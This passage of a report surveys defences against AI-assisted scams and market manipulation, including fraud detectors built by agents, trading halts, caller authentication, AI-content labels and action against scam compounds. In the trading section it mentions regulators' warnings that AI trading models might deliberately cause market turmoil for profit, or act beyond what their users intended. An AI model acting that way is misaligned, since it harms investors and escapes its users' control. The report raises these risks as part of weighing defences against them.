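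In *SAGE*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build the detectors. One agent examines a set of records, another writes a program to find the fraud in them, and a third repeatedly revises the program. It scores each version partly by how much fraud the program catches while flagging only one honest case in 10,000. That error rate is about as low as it needs to be, given the British figures.

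The agents' detectors scored an average of 41% higher than those built by other methods across five sets of records, one of them from a real business. The score rewards catching fraud and penalises false alarms. The agents could help a bank update its detectors quickly when scammers change their methods. But the tests used old records, which don't show how scammers would respond to a new detector, so the results don't show how much money a bank would save.

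They also don't show how well the detectors would catch a payment that Ruth makes herself from her own phone. The account that receives the money may be easier to spot. If forty strangers pay into a new account and its owner empties it within an hour each time, the pattern looks suspicious no matter how convincing the letters were. Britain's rules give the receiving bank a reason to look for that pattern.

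The evidence on how well such tools work in practice is only indirect. Twelve of the 23 British firms that answered Frontier Economics's questions had bought outside help against scams, mostly to learn what normal behaviour looks like for each customer. Losses fell, but the same firms also hired specialists, added warnings and held more payments, any of which could have caused the fall.

### Tracing orders and halting trades

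Stock markets already have something like the payment checks, because every order comes from an account. American brokers send their order details to a shared database called the Consolidated Audit Trail, which regulators can search for anyone who bought shortly before a false story and sold shortly after it. Since 2025 brokers haven't had to include customers' names, so investigators give the broker the account's code and ask whose it is. European and British firms must report suspicious orders to the regulator themselves. Records like these helped the FCA find Woolcott after his fake takeover bid, and a more convincing forged letter would not have hidden his trades.

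Tracing works less well if the account is in a stolen name, or if the liar and the trader are different people with no visible connection. It also happens after the manipulation, so it deters manipulators more than it protects the people they trade with.

Trading halts can take effect in time. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall stops trading for the rest of the day. Individual shares have narrower limits, usually 5% above or below the recent average price for the largest companies and 10% for most others. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

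These rules would have done little about the best-known false reports. The fake Pentagon picture moved the market by less than 1%, and the false tariff story pushed prices up, and the market-wide halt applies only to falls. Halts are more useful when a lie concerns one company, because an exchange can suspend trading in its shares for as long as the company takes to answer the rumour. But the cheapest shares often trade outside the exchanges, where the price limits don't apply. The SEC can suspend trading in them for up to ten business days, but Colin may have sold before it does, and his victims can't sell during the suspension.

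A five-minute pause might be particularly helpful if a false story set off thousands of AI trading agents at once, because it would give them plenty of time to look for a denial. But agents instructed to act on the first report without checking it would just sell when trading resumed. Brokers are in a better position to prevent this. American brokers already have to check orders against risk limits before sending them to an exchange. They could also make an agent wait, or ask its owner to confirm, when many agents suddenly try to make the same trade.

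Regulators have anticipated parts of this problem. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that an AI trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, and that many firms using similar models could all sell at once. In December 2025 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, listed the dangers of AI agents that act without human approval or go beyond what their users intended. But its advice was about agents that brokers use themselves, and brokers began connecting customers' own agents only in 2026.

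European rules require trading firms to mark orders generated by an algorithm. Extending this to customers' AI agents would let a regulator see whether a sudden fall in prices came from frightened people or from software that had read the same false post. It would also produce evidence on whether AI agents rush to make the same trades, which nobody has yet shown in a live market.

### Checking who is calling

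People are poor at recognising fakes. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers on deepfakes and found that people judged correctly about 56% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Many of those fakes are now old, and today's are better. Advice to listen for a robotic voice or look for strange hands will therefore protect fewer and fewer people.

Checking a request through a second channel works however good the fake is. If a parent gets a panicked call from her son asking for money, she can hang up and dial his usual number. A company can do the same when a supplier emails new bank details. Companies evidently don't do this often enough. In Singapore, losses from business email compromise nearly tripled to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, even as total scam losses fell, and victims often discovered the fraud only when they checked with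 the real business afterwards.

Some banks have made this kind of check automatic. When one of Singapore's large banks calls a customer, its app now shows a notification, so anyone called without one has good reason to hang up. Scams that began with a phone call fell by 49.1% in a year, according to the Singapore Police Force. The notifications may have contributed, but banks introduced them gradually, and the police were also cutting off tens of thousands of phone lines.

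Under STIR/SHAKEN, an American call authentication system, the phone company that originates a call adds a digital signature that records how confident the company is that the caller may use that number. This makes it harder to fake a bank's number. The system doesn't check the voice, so a scammer with a cloned voice and a legitimately bought number would pass. The signature can also get lost when a call crosses an older network. An American ruling from February 2024 treats AI voices as artificial voices under the law on automated calls, which generally makes it illegal to use them to call people who haven't agreed to it.

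Australia has concentrated on blocking scam calls and texts. Its telecoms companies stopped 109.9 million calls and 41.1 million texts in the last three months of 2025, according to the Australian Treasury. Since July 2026, a register has made it harder to send texts in a company's name. Reports of scam texts had already dropped from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025. But reports of online scams in which people lost money rose by 31.8%, the ACCC found, so some scammers may have changed how they reach people.

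Labels on AI-made content are probably the weakest of these defences against fraud. The EU's AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate, and people who publish deepfakes in the course of their work to disclose that the content is AI-made. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on sale until February 2027 to add the marks. Colin won't label Mark's photographs, and he could remove the machine-readable marks or use an open-weight model that never adds them. If people get used to seeing labels, they may trust an unlabelled fake more.

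Labels can help when the person spreading a fake isn't the person who made it. A news agency or a broker's AI agent could check a picture of an explosion for hidden marks before acting on it. A mark would be a good reason to stop, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence that the picture is real.

### Going after the scammers

Most scammers who target people in rich countries live somewhere else, so the police usually need help from abroad. In the first half of 2026, ten governments, including Singapore, Thailand and Canada, jointly arrested 3,000 people and seized about S$207 million from more than 101,000 frozen bank accounts, according to the Singapore Police Force. That is only about S$2,000 an account, so scammers seem to spread their money thinly or move it on quickly. Freezing accounts still helps, because scammers have to spend money or effort to replace each one.

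The United States has targeted the owners of scam compounds. In October 2025 it joined Britain in imposing sanctions on Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that it accused of running such compounds with forced labour. American prosecutors also sought to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin, roughly 17 times the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025. The company denied wrongdoing. In November the Justice Department set up a strike force against scam centres, and in January 2026 Cambodia arrested the group's chairman and sent him to China.

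Action like this can badly damage a large organisation, but a compound can reopen across a border, and many of the people inside are victims of trafficking. It doesn't affect someone like Colin, who has no compound. The police are more likely to catch the mules he depends on. Singapore investigated more than 2,900 suspected mules and scammers in the first half of 2026 and charged at least 470. Since December 2025 its courts have been able to sentence scammers to caning, which many human rights groups regard as torture.

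A bill before Singapore's parliament would let the police share scam data more widely with banks, telecoms companies and online platforms. Another proposed change would allow fines of up to S$10 million for platforms that ignore anti-scam rules. In November 2025, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would increase the penalties for fraud committed with AI.

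The Singaporean bill looks more useful, because it builds on a trial in which sharing data uncovered accounts nobody had reported. Fraud is already a crime in the United States, with or without AI, and a longer sentence won't deter a scammer who doesn't expect to face an American court. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant used AI.
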